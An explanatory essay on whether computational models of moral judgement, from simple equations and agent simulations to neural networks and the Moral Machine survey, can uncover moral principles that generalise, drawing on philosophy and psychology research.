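# Using AI to Study Human Morality: Can Computational Models Find Moral Principles That Generalise?

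## What the models describe: judgements, behaviour and moral principles

The computational study of morality uses computer models to investigate how people judge right and wrong, and how they act when something moral is at stake. It draws on psychology, computer science and philosophy. Some researchers collect large numbers of human verdicts on moral cases and look for an equation or program that reproduces them. Others put the same questions to language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text), or build artificial populations and study how cooperation spreads through them. Most hope to find principles that generalise, meaning that they hold beyond the cases, people and situations they came from.

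Studies in this field often use cases like this one. A driverless car's brakes fail while four people in their seventies are crossing in one lane and one child is crossing in the other. The car can steer into either lane but cannot stop. Suppose researchers show thousands of people this case and many variants with different numbers, ages and positions, much as the online Moral Machine experiment did. They train a model on the answers, and it predicts that 62 per cent of new respondents will spare the four in the original case. If the prediction is right, what have the researchers learned?

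Researchers have learned something about how people answer vignettes, which are short written or drawn cases. They do not yet know what those people would do while driving, why they answered as they did, or how anyone ought to program a self-driving car, and each of these questions needs its own evidence.

### Judgement, behaviour and principle

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act, person or policy is right, wrong, better or worse, such as "The car should spare the four." Moral behaviour is what a person does when something moral is at stake, and it may differ from what they judge to be right.

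People may judge a car's behaviour to be moral and still be reluctant to buy the car. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports online surveys of Americans about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for the car to kill its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy such a car. The median answer was 19 on a 100-point scale, against 50 for a car that always protects its passengers. A model trained only on the moral verdicts would therefore poorly predict which cars people would buy. Even the purchase ratings are only stated intentions, since no participant was spending money.

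Driving simulations come somewhat closer to behaviour than rating scales do, because participants have to act by steering. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had participants in a virtual car choose between two lanes with different obstacles in each. Participants generally spared as many of the simulated people as they could, although they presumably knew that nobody would get hurt.

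A researcher can draw a descriptive principle from a pattern like this. Such a principle is a rule that accounts for how people in fact judge or act, such as "Drivers steer towards the smaller group". The rule can fit a population even if nobody has it in mind and it fits no particular person. If half of a population always spares the child and the other half always spares the larger group, a rule that gives some weight to age and some to numbers will match the population's average but not any individual in it.

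A normative principle is a rule about how people or machines ought to act. Barrett (2026) points out in *Morality* that the word "morality" can refer either to what is actually good or bad or to what people consider good or bad. Cognitive scientists have mostly studied the latter.

Germany has normative principles for almost exactly the case of the four and the child. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister, ruled out any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Commission member Christoph Lütge said in an interview for the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that a car that must hit either a child or an older person should not decide by personal characteristics at all. A federal law followed in 2021, requiring that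 the driving system give no weight to personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable (quoted in Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022, *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*).

If nine in ten respondents would save the child because it is a child, that would be a good descriptive principle, but a car built to follow it would fail the German requirement, which excludes age from consideration. The official rules leave it partly open whether four lives outweigh one. The commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another, yet it allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Kriebitz and colleagues think the Act is probably closer to prohibiting such trade-offs than allowing them, and they ask for a clearer statement.

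Two families of normative principle come up constantly in this research. Under consequence-based principles (consequentialism), whether an act is right depends on its outcomes. The best-known version is utilitarianism, associated with Jeremy Bentham, which in driving studies usually means minimising casualties. Under duty-based principles (deontology, associated with Immanuel Kant), people must follow certain rules whatever the outcome. One such rule might forbid steering into a person who would otherwise have been safe.

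Neither family settles the case without further choices. A consequentialist who counts lives will spare the four, but one who counts the years of life ahead may well spare the child, who could have seventy years left while the four older people have perhaps fifty between them. Psychologists also use these labels to describe what people do. When Faulhaber and colleagues call their participants' decisions utilitarian, they are describing a pattern in the choices, which several different ways of deciding could produce.

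### Three kinds of model

In this field, a model is a piece of mathematics or software that represents some part of moral life. Researchers use three main types, each of which produces a different kind of result.

The most transparent kind is an equation with readable parts. For the driverless car, a very simple one gives each group a value V:

V = a × (number of people) + b × (number of children)

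It then turns the difference between the two values into a probability that a respondent will spare group 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

If the values are equal, P is one half; the further V₁ exceeds V₂, the closer P comes to 1. To fit the model, a computer adjusts a and b until the probabilities match people's answers as closely as possible. Suppose it settles on a = 0.5 and b = 1 (invented numbers). The four older people are then worth 2 and the child 1.5, a difference of 0.5, so P is about 62 per cent. If an adult replaces the child, P rises to about 82 per cent. With these values, anyone can see from the equation that one child counts for as much as three adults. An equation or program becomes a cognitive model when researchers propose that its parts stand for steps or quantities in a person's thinking. That proposal is a hypothesis, and a good fit does not establish it.

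A black-box model lacks this readability. The usual example is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, often millions, arranged in layers. Training adjusts all of them together until the network's outputs match the answers in the data. The network might also arrive at 62 per cent for the four and the child, but no single number inside it represents "child" or "how much a child counts". But it can pick up combinations that nobody thought to write into an equation. For example, respondents might strongly favour children except when the child is crossing against a red light and the adults are not.

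In an agent-based simulation, the researcher writes rules for many simple agents, lets them interact, and observes what happens to the whole population. For example, in an artificial car market, every agent would be safer on average if all cars minimised casualties, but each agent buys whichever car best protects its own passengers. The roads fill up with self-protective cars, which is worse for everyone. Bonnefon and colleagues call this situation a social dilemma. The simulation shows what would happen if buyers behaved this way, but only data about real buyers can establish whether they do.

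### Prediction, explanation and justification

A model of moral judgement can be assessed on prediction, explanation and justification, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. A model predicts if it gets the answers right for cases that were not used to fit it. It explains a judgement if it identifies what produces that judgement, so that it also gets the answer right when the cause changes. A judgement is justified if there are good reasons to accept it and to let it guide what a person or a machine does.

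A model can predict moral judgements without explaining or justifying them. For example, a study might use only vignettes in which the car is already heading for the smaller group. One respondent wants the car to stay in its lane because that kills fewer people. Another wants the same because they believe a car must never steer into someone who was out of danger. A neural network trained on these answers could predict new ones almost perfectly, as long as the new vignettes shared the same layout. It would not explain the answers, because both principles lead to the same one every time. If the car were heading for the larger group instead, the two respondents would disagree, and the training data would not show how many people hold each view. The network's accuracy would not justify the answers either, because it measures only how well the network predicts what respondents say, and would be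 just as high if they were all mistaken.

Real answers contain hints of the same problem. In one of the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, average approval for sacrificing a car's passenger to save a single pedestrian was 23 per cent. One person dies either way, so a rule that only counts deaths would not favour either option, but the respondents clearly had a preference. Their approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved, which suggests that they cared about the number of deaths and something else too. They could have been reluctant to have the car kill its own passenger, or felt that passengers are owed special protection, but the 23 per cent figure alone is not enough to tell which.

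Asking people for their reasons is an unreliable remedy. Barrett describes moral dumbfounding, in which people hold a strong moral judgement but cannot explain its basis. This supports the view that at least some moral judgement happens without conscious reflection. If so, a modeller has to weigh people's own accounts alongside other evidence.

Even a complete explanation of why people make a moral judgement would not settle whether the judgement is justified. If researchers proved that people spare the child because seeing a child in danger triggers a protective emotion, some would take this as a reason to trust the judgement and others as a reason to discount it. The finding is compatible with both views. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought".

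In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen, with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, considered a Moral Turing Test, which *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) later summarised. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by a machine, with identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. Allen, Varner and Zinser saw several problems with the test, including that being indistinguishable from a human may be too low a standard. A machine that perfectly predicted and copied human choices would pass, even though it would copy the bad ones too.

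### Rules from above and learning from examples

The 2000 paper also helped to start a distinction that still organises much of the field. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that he began by asking whether ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. This question led to the "top-down" approach in *Moral Machines*, which he later wrote with Wendell Wallach. In this approach, a person writes the moral rules and the machine applies them to particular cases. The German requirements follow this approach, since they set out in advance that manufacturers must put human life before property and disregard personal characteristics.

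In a "bottom-up" approach, the machine develops its responses from examples, trial and error, or feedback. Wallach (2007) traced the inspiration for such methods to evolution, child development, theories of learning, and engineers' practice of adjusting a system until it does what it should. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* describes a small example in which a simulated agent learns to trade off monetary profit against fair dealing in a "gridworld", a simple artificial environment. The agent uses reinforcement learning, which means it adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The designer of such a system does not need to specify the right action for every situation, but someone still has to decide what to reward.

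Both approaches have drawbacks. Explicit rules make the moral commitments visible, and Allen notes that they can also be used to explain a decision afterwards. But it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply without ambiguity. Kriebitz and colleagues observe that the German Act does not define "personal characteristics", so it is unclear whether a car may take into account that one pedestrian was breaking the traffic rules. Some rules also require more information than any machine could gather. Strictly following an instruction to produce the best consequences, for example, would mean predicting consequences that continue indefinitely.

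Learning systems cope better with new situations and limited information. But according to Allen, once they become complex, it is often unclear why they produced a particular outcome. They can also learn preferences that nobody chose to give them. If most respondents favour the child, a car trained on their answers will favour children too, even if its makers never discussed age.

Allen favoured giving a machine both trained reactions for acting quickly and explicit principles for reviewing the results and correcting the reactions later. In 2010 he thought the reviewing was so hard that it might be science fiction. Allen and colleagues had earlier noted that some philosophers would reject calculating with moral theories altogether. These philosophers hold that a good person has certain virtues, so the task would be to give a machine the right tendencies to react.

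The distinction comes from people trying to build machines, but it applies equally to researchers who only want to describe human beings. A researcher working from above takes a rule such as "spare the greater number" and checks how many of the answers it accounts for, while one working from below has a program search the answers for regularities. Many models do some of both. In the equation for the driverless car, a person decided in advance that the number of people and whether they were children mattered, and the data only set the weights of those factors. If respondents also cared about who had the green light, fitting the equation to their answers would not reveal this, because the equation has no term for traffic lights.

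## Why use models at all, and whether there are principles to find

One reason to build models of moral judgement is that gaps are easier to spot in an equation than in a theory written in ordinary prose. Anyone who reads the equation for the driverless car can see that it has no term for traffic lights. "People weigh up the harm to each group" sounds complete, but it leaves open whether the lights matter, whether a child's death is a greater harm than an adult's, and what people do when the harms are equal. None of the reasons for building models shows that moral judgement has general principles behind it, which is a separate and much older dispute among philosophers.

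### What a programmer has to spell out

A computer cannot run a vague instruction. To turn "people weigh up the harm" into a program, someone has to decide what counts as harm, how to measure it, and whether two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one. Guest and Martin (2021), in *How computational modeling can force theory building in psychological science*, recommend modelling to psychologists because it makes them specify intuitions that they would otherwise leave unexamined.

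*Machine Ethics* (Pereira and Lopes, 2020), a book-length dialogue by a computer scientist and a philosophy teacher, applies similar reasoning to morality. It takes up the physicist Richard Feynman's premise that people understand only what they can build. On this view, trying to build a moral machine is also a way of trying to understand human morality. Pereira adds in *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery* that we don't yet understand human morals precisely enough to program them into a machine.

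Pereira and Lopes illustrate their point with a game in which a robot has to rescue a princess from a castle. It can cross one of two bridges, one guarded by a giant spider and the other by a ninja. The robot starts with utilitarian reasoning, works out that it is more likely to survive a fight with the ninja, and kills him. The princess then refuses to be saved by something that kills humans, so for the next attempt the programmers give the robot a rule against killing humans that overrides its utilitarian reasoning. A person could believe for years in both getting the best result and not killing people without asking which should take priority, but the programmers had to decide before the robot could try again.

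But the programmers supplied the answer themselves, and nothing in the game shows that people would rank the two rules the same way. The same problem can arise whenever programmers fill gaps in a theory. They may choose whatever is easiest to code, and if the model then fails to match people's judgements, it is unclear whether the theory or their addition is at fault.

If people understand only what they can build, as Feynman's premise holds, then failing to build something reveals a gap in their understanding. But building it does not show that they understand it, because engineers can also build black-box models that they do not understand.

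### Cases and interventions that are out of reach

Researchers can run a model on far more cases than they could put to people. Twenty yes-or-no details, such as whether a pedestrian is a child or whether the light is green, produce more than a million versions of one vignette. A fitted equation can predict the response to each version in moments. Researchers can then pick the few hundred on which two rival theories disagree most and show only those to participants.

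Problems arise when the predictions replace the participants. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett describe several roles that scientists imagine for AI, including a "Surrogate" that stands in for hard-to-get data such as human answers, and a "Quant" that analyses datasets too large or complex for people. They warn of an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that their AI tools can test. For example, if a million versions of a vignette all combine the same twenty details, and people's judgements depend on a twenty-first, such as whether the driver had ignored a warning about the brakes, running the model on every version will not reveal it.

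Researchers can also use a simulation to change the moral make-up of an entire population. It would be impossible and unethical to remove guilt from half the people in a real town and follow their descendants for several generations. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021), in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, review simulations that compare artificial agents with and without the ability to recognise intentions, make commitments, apologise or feel guilt. In the guilt simulations, according to Pereira, most agents tended to play selfishly when none of them had guilt. When the researchers gave a moderate amount of guilt to a few agents, it spread through the population and cooperation increased.

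After harming another agent, these agents impose a penalty on themselves and change their later behaviour. Pereira says this is guilt in a pragmatic sense, not a Freudian one. The result therefore applies to agents whose guilt works this way, in games whose pay-offs make cooperation worthwhile. Pereira and colleagues go further and consider their conclusions generalisable across cultures, because they see the capacities they model as basic elements of most moral systems. That may be true, but evidence for it would have to come from studying actual moral systems.

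Pereira and colleagues favour simulation partly because they distrust the main alternative, fitting statistical models to people's answers. They call such models "blind" and worry that the models perpetuate mistakes, since the most popular solution to a dilemma need not be the right one. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix makes a related complaint about researchers who rate an algorithm's ethics by its agreement with survey answers. LaCroix objects that they use survey data as a proxy for moral facts, when they can only measure how closely the algorithm matches average opinion.

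This is a good objection to copying popular answers into machines but a poor one to studying them, because a descriptive principle has to account for people's mistakes as well as their wiser judgements. Researchers who use simulations also need data about real people to tell whether the artificial guilt resembles anything people feel.

### What a good fit leaves out

Fitting a model to data also measures how much a theory fails to explain. Suppose the equation for the driverless car predicts that 62 per cent of respondents will spare the four older people, and 75 per cent do. The gap of 13 percentage points is called the residual. The verbal theory that people "care about both numbers and age" is compatible with either figure, so it could not have exposed this gap. If the residual is large mainly when the child is crossing against a red light, the modeller learns where to look for the missing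 factor. Scientific Regret Minimization, a method for extracting readable principles from large datasets, builds on this idea. Some of the residual may be noise, since the same people might answer differently next week.

A neural network that predicts moral verdicts with only a small residual could easily give its makers what Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understand something more deeply than they do. A related illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or can represent every standpoint, when it carries those of its developers and its training data. If the answers came mostly from young men who enjoy online quizzes, a small residual shows only that the model predicts that group's answers well.

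Messeri and Crockett do not oppose using AI in research, but they worry that one way of asking questions could crowd out the others, leaving science less innovative and more prone to error. In the study of morality, this might displace long interviews or fieldwork in a community, whose results are hard to turn into a score. They doubt that better technology will remove the danger, because it arises from how scientists decide what to trust, and they think more human-like tools could make it worse. Their article is a conceptual analysis supported by psychological research on trust and understanding, and it does not measure how often modellers fall for these illusions.

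### From new cases to general principles

Even a modeller who avoids all of these mistakes is making a bet that there is something general to find. The usual argument in favour of the bet has three premises:

1. People judge new cases systematically.
2. A finite mind can do this only by using general principles.
3. Researchers can write those principles down.

There is good evidence for a modest version of the first premise. Hardly anyone has had to choose between a car's passenger and a group of pedestrians, but people surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues could still judge such cases, and their approval of sacrificing the passenger rose with the number of people saved. These judgments are systematic enough to support the next step of the argument, although they do not show that people would be consistent across every conceivable case.

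The second premise relies on the fact that a person has met a limited number of cases but might be asked about an unlimited number. A list of remembered verdicts would run out, so the person must have something more general. The best-known version of this argument compares moral judgement with language. English speakers can tell that "the cat sat on the mat" is a proper sentence and that "mat the on cat sat" is not. They can do the same for sentences nobody has said before, even though most could not explain the rules.

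In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared describing people's sense of justice to how linguists describe a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical. Linguists need principles that go well beyond the rules speakers can recite, and Rawls expected an account of moral capacities to go beyond the standards people cite in everyday life.

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, later turned the comparison into a research programme, which he set out in *Universal moral grammar* (2007) and other works. Much of the programme concerns trolley problems, dilemmas that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In one version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think it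 is permissible to divert the trolley but not to push the man, although both actions would sacrifice one person to save five.

Mikhail explains the difference in two stages. First, the mind converts the description of the case into a structured representation of the action, which includes the order of events, their causes, and the effects the agent intends. In the footbridge case, the collision with the man is the means of stopping the trolley, while in the side-track case, the death is a side effect of turning the trolley away. Second, the mind applies a small set of rules to this structure. They include prohibitions on killing and on unwanted physical contact, and the principle of double effect, which, roughly, permits an otherwise forbidden act if the harm is neither the aim nor the means, the good outweighs the harm, and no better option is available.

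Researchers can test for a moral grammar by writing pairs of vignettes that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, then checking whether people's verdicts change. Even if the verdicts change as predicted, the rules may describe the pattern in people's answers without producing it. The comparison with language is also limited, because a sentence is grammatical in a dialect if all its native speakers accept it, whereas an entire society can approve of something that is wrong. Moral grammar is therefore a candidate for a descriptive principle, and a normative principle would need a different defence.

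A finite mind could also do without rules of this kind by storing cases and treating each new one like the most similar case it remembers. This works only if its measure of similarity applies to cases it has not seen, and such a measure would be general. So the second premise is plausible if "general principles" covers any procedure that extends to new cases, but much less so if it means rules that can be written down, like Mikhail's.

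### The particularist denial

Some philosophers, called particularists, reject the search for moral principles altogether. Their opponents are called generalists. The most influential particularist is Jonathan Dancy, who holds that moral thought does not depend on having a suitable stock of principles. His main argument starts from holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can count in favour of one act and against another, or not count at all, depending on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour may be a reason to make it, especially if the mood is too sombre, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive.

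In the driverless car equation, holism means that the weights are not fixed. For example, b, the weight on a pedestrian being a child, might be large in one situation, zero in another and negative in a third. This does not yet rule out principles. Generalists reply that the way context changes a reason could itself follow rules, as it already does in respectable moral theories. On one reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour only if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law. A modeller can do the same by adding a term for the combination of two features. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists respond that this depends on what moral properties ultimately are, which holism alone does not settle.

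Much of this debate concerns what makes acts right, which no model of people's verdicts could decide. But particularists also have a view of moral competence, which bears directly on whether there are principles for models to find. The philosopher John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, compared the good person's knowledge to perception: they see what a situation calls for rather than working it out from universal principles. This may well describe how moral judgement feels, but it is weak evidence against hidden rules. A fluent speaker can likewise just see that a sentence is wrong, even if grammar consists of rules.

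Particularists can also point to the record of attempts to write moral principles down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* compares these attempts to the search for definitions of concepts such as knowledge and truth. Brilliant philosophers have spent their lives trying to state exactly when these concepts apply, with hardly any agreed results, and a plausible explanation is that no such analysis exists. This is evidence against exceptionless principles short enough for a philosopher to propose and defend. It is weaker evidence against longer ones, since nobody has been trying to write principles with several hundred clauses.

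The best-known reply to the particularists appeals to how people learn moral words. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) begin with an example of how descriptive information changes a moral verdict. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and judges it right. When they find out that many more lives were lost as a result, they return to their first verdict. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples like these and then apply the words to new acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms. Since people can do it, they conclude that right acts must share such a pattern.

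The view that there is no such pattern is called the shapelessness thesis, because it holds that right acts have no common shape when described in non-moral terms. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends particularists who accept this thesis and concludes that the arguments of Jackson and his co-authors do not rule out their position. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that if moral and other evaluative words resist translation into neutral ones, the cause may be general factors that are not specific to evaluation. The difficulty of describing all unjust acts in neutral words would then not show that morality is unusually unprincipled.

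### A network trained on moral cases

Dancy's more practical response to the argument from learning was to suggest that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. A network follows rules of a sort, such as the formula that adjusts its connections during training, but nobody has to give it a moral rule like "killing is wrong".

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion, and in the mid-2000s he began publishing on networks that sort moral cases. *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (Guarini, 2013) presents a version called the Moral Case Classifier. Its cases involve two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom either kills the other or allows the other to die. The vocabulary also contains six motives, such as revenge, and eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. The network receives each case one phrase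 at a time and keeps a copy of its previous internal state as a kind of working memory. In training, the target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Some of these cases have the same structure as a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a person wakes up connected to a sick violinist who will die unless he can use that person's kidneys for nine months. The training set included four cases of allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden, all permissible, and four of killing someone for the same reason, all impermissible. The test set had 33 cases of each type, and the network classified all of them the same way as the matching training cases.

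So the network learned from examples and extended what it had learned, although nobody had given it a moral rule. This much supports Dancy. To find out how the network did this, Guarini first gave it fragments of cases. It classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although he had never directly trained it on that sentence. When he then replaced the verb with a meaningless filler, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and escaped a burden as a result, the network answered "permissible". Killing seemed to push the verdict towards impermissible and escaping a burden towards permissible, with killing having the stronger effect when both were present.

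The network's internal states suggested a similar conclusion. The network has 24 units between input and output, so each case corresponds to a point in a 24-dimensional space. Guarini used a standard statistical technique to find the direction along which the points varied most, and the cases' positions along it neatly separated the permissible from the impermissible. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, escaping a burden and relieving extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

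Surprisingly, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, on a measure of distance that accounts for how the points spread out, even though the network's output for it was "impermissible". Guarini argues that killing counts against the act and escaping a burden counts in its favour in both the internal units and the output, but that their relative strength changes between the two. If the network treated "killing to escape a burden" as one indivisible item, he argues, it would be hard to explain why these cases lie so close to the permissible ones.

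Guarini concludes that the network contains implicit contributory standards. Under a contributory standard, a feature counts for or against an act but need not decide the matter. In Guarini's weak form, the feature always counts in the same direction, though its strength can vary with the context. Planning a killing in advance makes it worse if the killer is a bank robber, but in a war of self-defence, careful planning may make killing less bad because it helps to limit the violence.

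The network is a less decisive test of the debate than it may appear. Guarini's evidence counts most directly against the idea that features contribute only as indivisible combinations, and Dancy's holism is more moderate than that. A fairer test of Dancy's view would need training cases in which the same feature sometimes counts for an act and sometimes against it. The training method may also have influenced the result. Guarini gave the network verdicts on incomplete cases as each description unfolded, because this worked much better than waiting for the end. Verdicts on parts of cases may well lead a network to treat those parts as separate contributions.

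The cases use a fixed vocabulary, and the researcher chose the target verdicts. The network learned them, which shows that these verdicts have a pattern, but the verdicts of real people may not. Some of the inputs also contain moral judgments. Calling the victims "innocents" is partly a moral judgment, whereas Jackson and his co-authors claim that there is a pattern in purely descriptive terms.

The network helps with the question of whether part of moral grammar is innate. Mikhail and others have argued that it must be, because children receive too little moral instruction to learn what they evidently know. Guarini notes that nobody told the network which cases were similar. It developed its own similarity space as a by-product of learning to classify. A lack of direct teaching is therefore not enough to show that a piece of moral knowledge is innate, although a small network with handpicked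 examples cannot show how children acquire it.

### Whether a learnable pattern has to be short

Suppose Jackson and his co-authors are right that there is a pattern in human moral judgement. The third premise of the argument for principles is that researchers can write it down. In one sense, they almost certainly can. Most philosophers on both sides accept that two acts can differ morally only if they also differ in some non-moral way, so in theory one could list every possible situation in complete detail with the correct verdict beside it. Both sides also agree that such a list would not be a principle, because it would be enormous and full of irrelevant detail, and would explain nothing.

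Guarini's network is a more manageable example. With 8 input units, 24 internal units, 24 memory units and one output, it has 792 adjustable connections if all the units in neighbouring layers are connected. Those 792 numbers and the formula for combining them are an exact description of what the network has learned, and the numbers fit on a page or two. Yet no person could use them to think through a case, or learn from reading them why killing in self-defence differs from killing for revenge.

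A pattern can therefore be learnable without being a short principle. A system with enough capacity and suitable examples may learn a pattern that people cannot state or use because it is too long to hold in mind at once. Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough to serve as a premise in practical reasoning, an idea that also appears throughout his earlier *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010). He notes that part of a pattern may be surveyable when the rest is not. "Killing counts against an act" could hold with only a few exceptions, while the list of everything that makes a killing somewhat worse or less bad goes on indefinitely. The short standard would be true and useful, but it would not settle hard cases.

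Several philosophers have proposed principles of roughly this kind. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as containing an unstated "that's it" clause, so that a lie is wrong if no other principle overrides that verdict given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little take it to mean that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which would exclude a game in which deception is part of the fun. These versions handle exceptions well in conversation, but a programmer would still have to specify which principles override which, or which conditions are normal, and that would add back the length the principle saved.

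The length of a principle also depends on the vocabulary used to state it. "Minimise harm" is only two words long because it doesn't spell out what counts as harm. The principle of double effect is fairly short once someone has established which harms are means and which are side effects, but working that out from an ordinary description may take most of the effort. A short principle can be a poor guide for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with the rule "buy low and sell high", which defines success on the stock market but hardly helps anyone choose a share.

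Some generalists still think there must be exceptionless principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person can judge reliably across a full range of new situations, and that this would be impossible unless a finite number of considerations interacted in regular ways. Critics reply that nobody's wisdom extends that far and that even a highly skilled judge may fail in an utterly novel situation. If the critics are right, human competence requires only a pattern that holds across the kinds of situation people have learned to deal with. A principle that accurately describes that pattern could still be useless in unfamiliar situations.

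Researchers can therefore measure how short the principles of human moral judgement can be. They can fit a simple equation and a large neural network to the same verdicts and compare their predictions on new cases. If an equation with five terms does nearly as well as the network, those verdicts follow a short principle or something very close to one. If the predictions keep improving with every term researchers add, even past the hundredth, the pattern may be real and learnable but too long to state usefully. Guarini's 326 cases, with verdicts chosen by one philosopher, cannot show which is true of people in general. For that, researchers need many people's judgements on many different cases.

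## Collecting moral judgements: what is asked, and of whom

Before fitting any model, a researcher must decide how to word the question, which cases to ask about, whom to ask, and whether the verdict is about a person or a machine. Any of these decisions can change which principle the answers appear to support. The Moral Machine experiment asked internet volunteers to choose between two outcomes of an invented accident involving a driverless car. Critics have since objected to several parts of that design.

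### The Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016 as what its makers called a "serious game". Each screen showed a driverless car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, in which different groups would die. Visitors were asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on one outcome. The game went viral. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories, up to December 2017.

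The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six were about the characters: their species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were about the situation: whether the car would have to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Awad and colleagues used a computer program to build each dilemma from a cast of 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. For an age dilemma, the program drew one to five pairs of characters of the same gender but different ages, such as a girl and an elderly woman. It put the younger characters in one group and the older ones in the other. For a number dilemma, it gave both groups the same characters, then added extras to one. It set the three situational factors at random each time. A full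 session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character factors and one completely random. Even without the completely random ones, there were about 26 million possible dilemmas.

This randomisation let the researchers isolate one factor at a time by averaging over the others. For age, their measure, the average marginal component effect, is the probability of sparing the younger group minus the probability of sparing the older one. The difference was 0.49. One of the two groups always survives, so the probabilities add up to 1, and people must have spared the younger group about 75 per cent of the time (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49).

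People most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to favour pedestrians crossing legally, characters of higher status, women and the physically fit. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. People were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, while the criminal ranked below the dog but above the cat.

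Awad and colleagues scored the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents on all nine factors, then used an algorithm to group countries with similar scores into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The clusters differ mostly in the strength of their preferences. In the Eastern cluster, for example, the preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere. The Southern cluster had stronger preferences for the young, women and the fit, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

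Some of these differences correlated with differences in countries' economies and institutions. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and those in countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more sharply between executives and homeless people. The researchers did not try to establish the causes of these correlations.

Nobody selected the participants to represent their countries. Only 27 per cent of those who gave demographic information were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. The large number of decisions makes the random error tiny, but it does not correct the bias of a skewed sample. Awad and colleagues therefore reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, gender, income and education, and the direction and order of the effects hardly changed. But reweighting cannot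 correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, people who enjoy answering dilemmas about fatal accidents may judge them differently from otherwise similar people who choose not to take part.

### The missing option

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that cars should ignore gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered. They recruited samples that roughly matched the US and British populations, then excluded more than a fifth of participants for failing attention checks, which left 2,352 people. Participants answered a separate question about each of eight factors. About half had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that does the opposite, and their answers closely resembled the Moral Machine results. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of men and women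 equally.

Of those forced to choose, 87.7 per cent would save women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could also choose equal treatment did so. These figures are compatible because a person can believe that gender should not matter and still save the woman if they have to pick someone. A forced choice does not distinguish that slight preference from a firm conviction. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every factor except the number of lives.

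Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. They wrote that describing the third car as one that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have been just as accurate. They added that Moral Machine players who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and decided by some other feature, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared.

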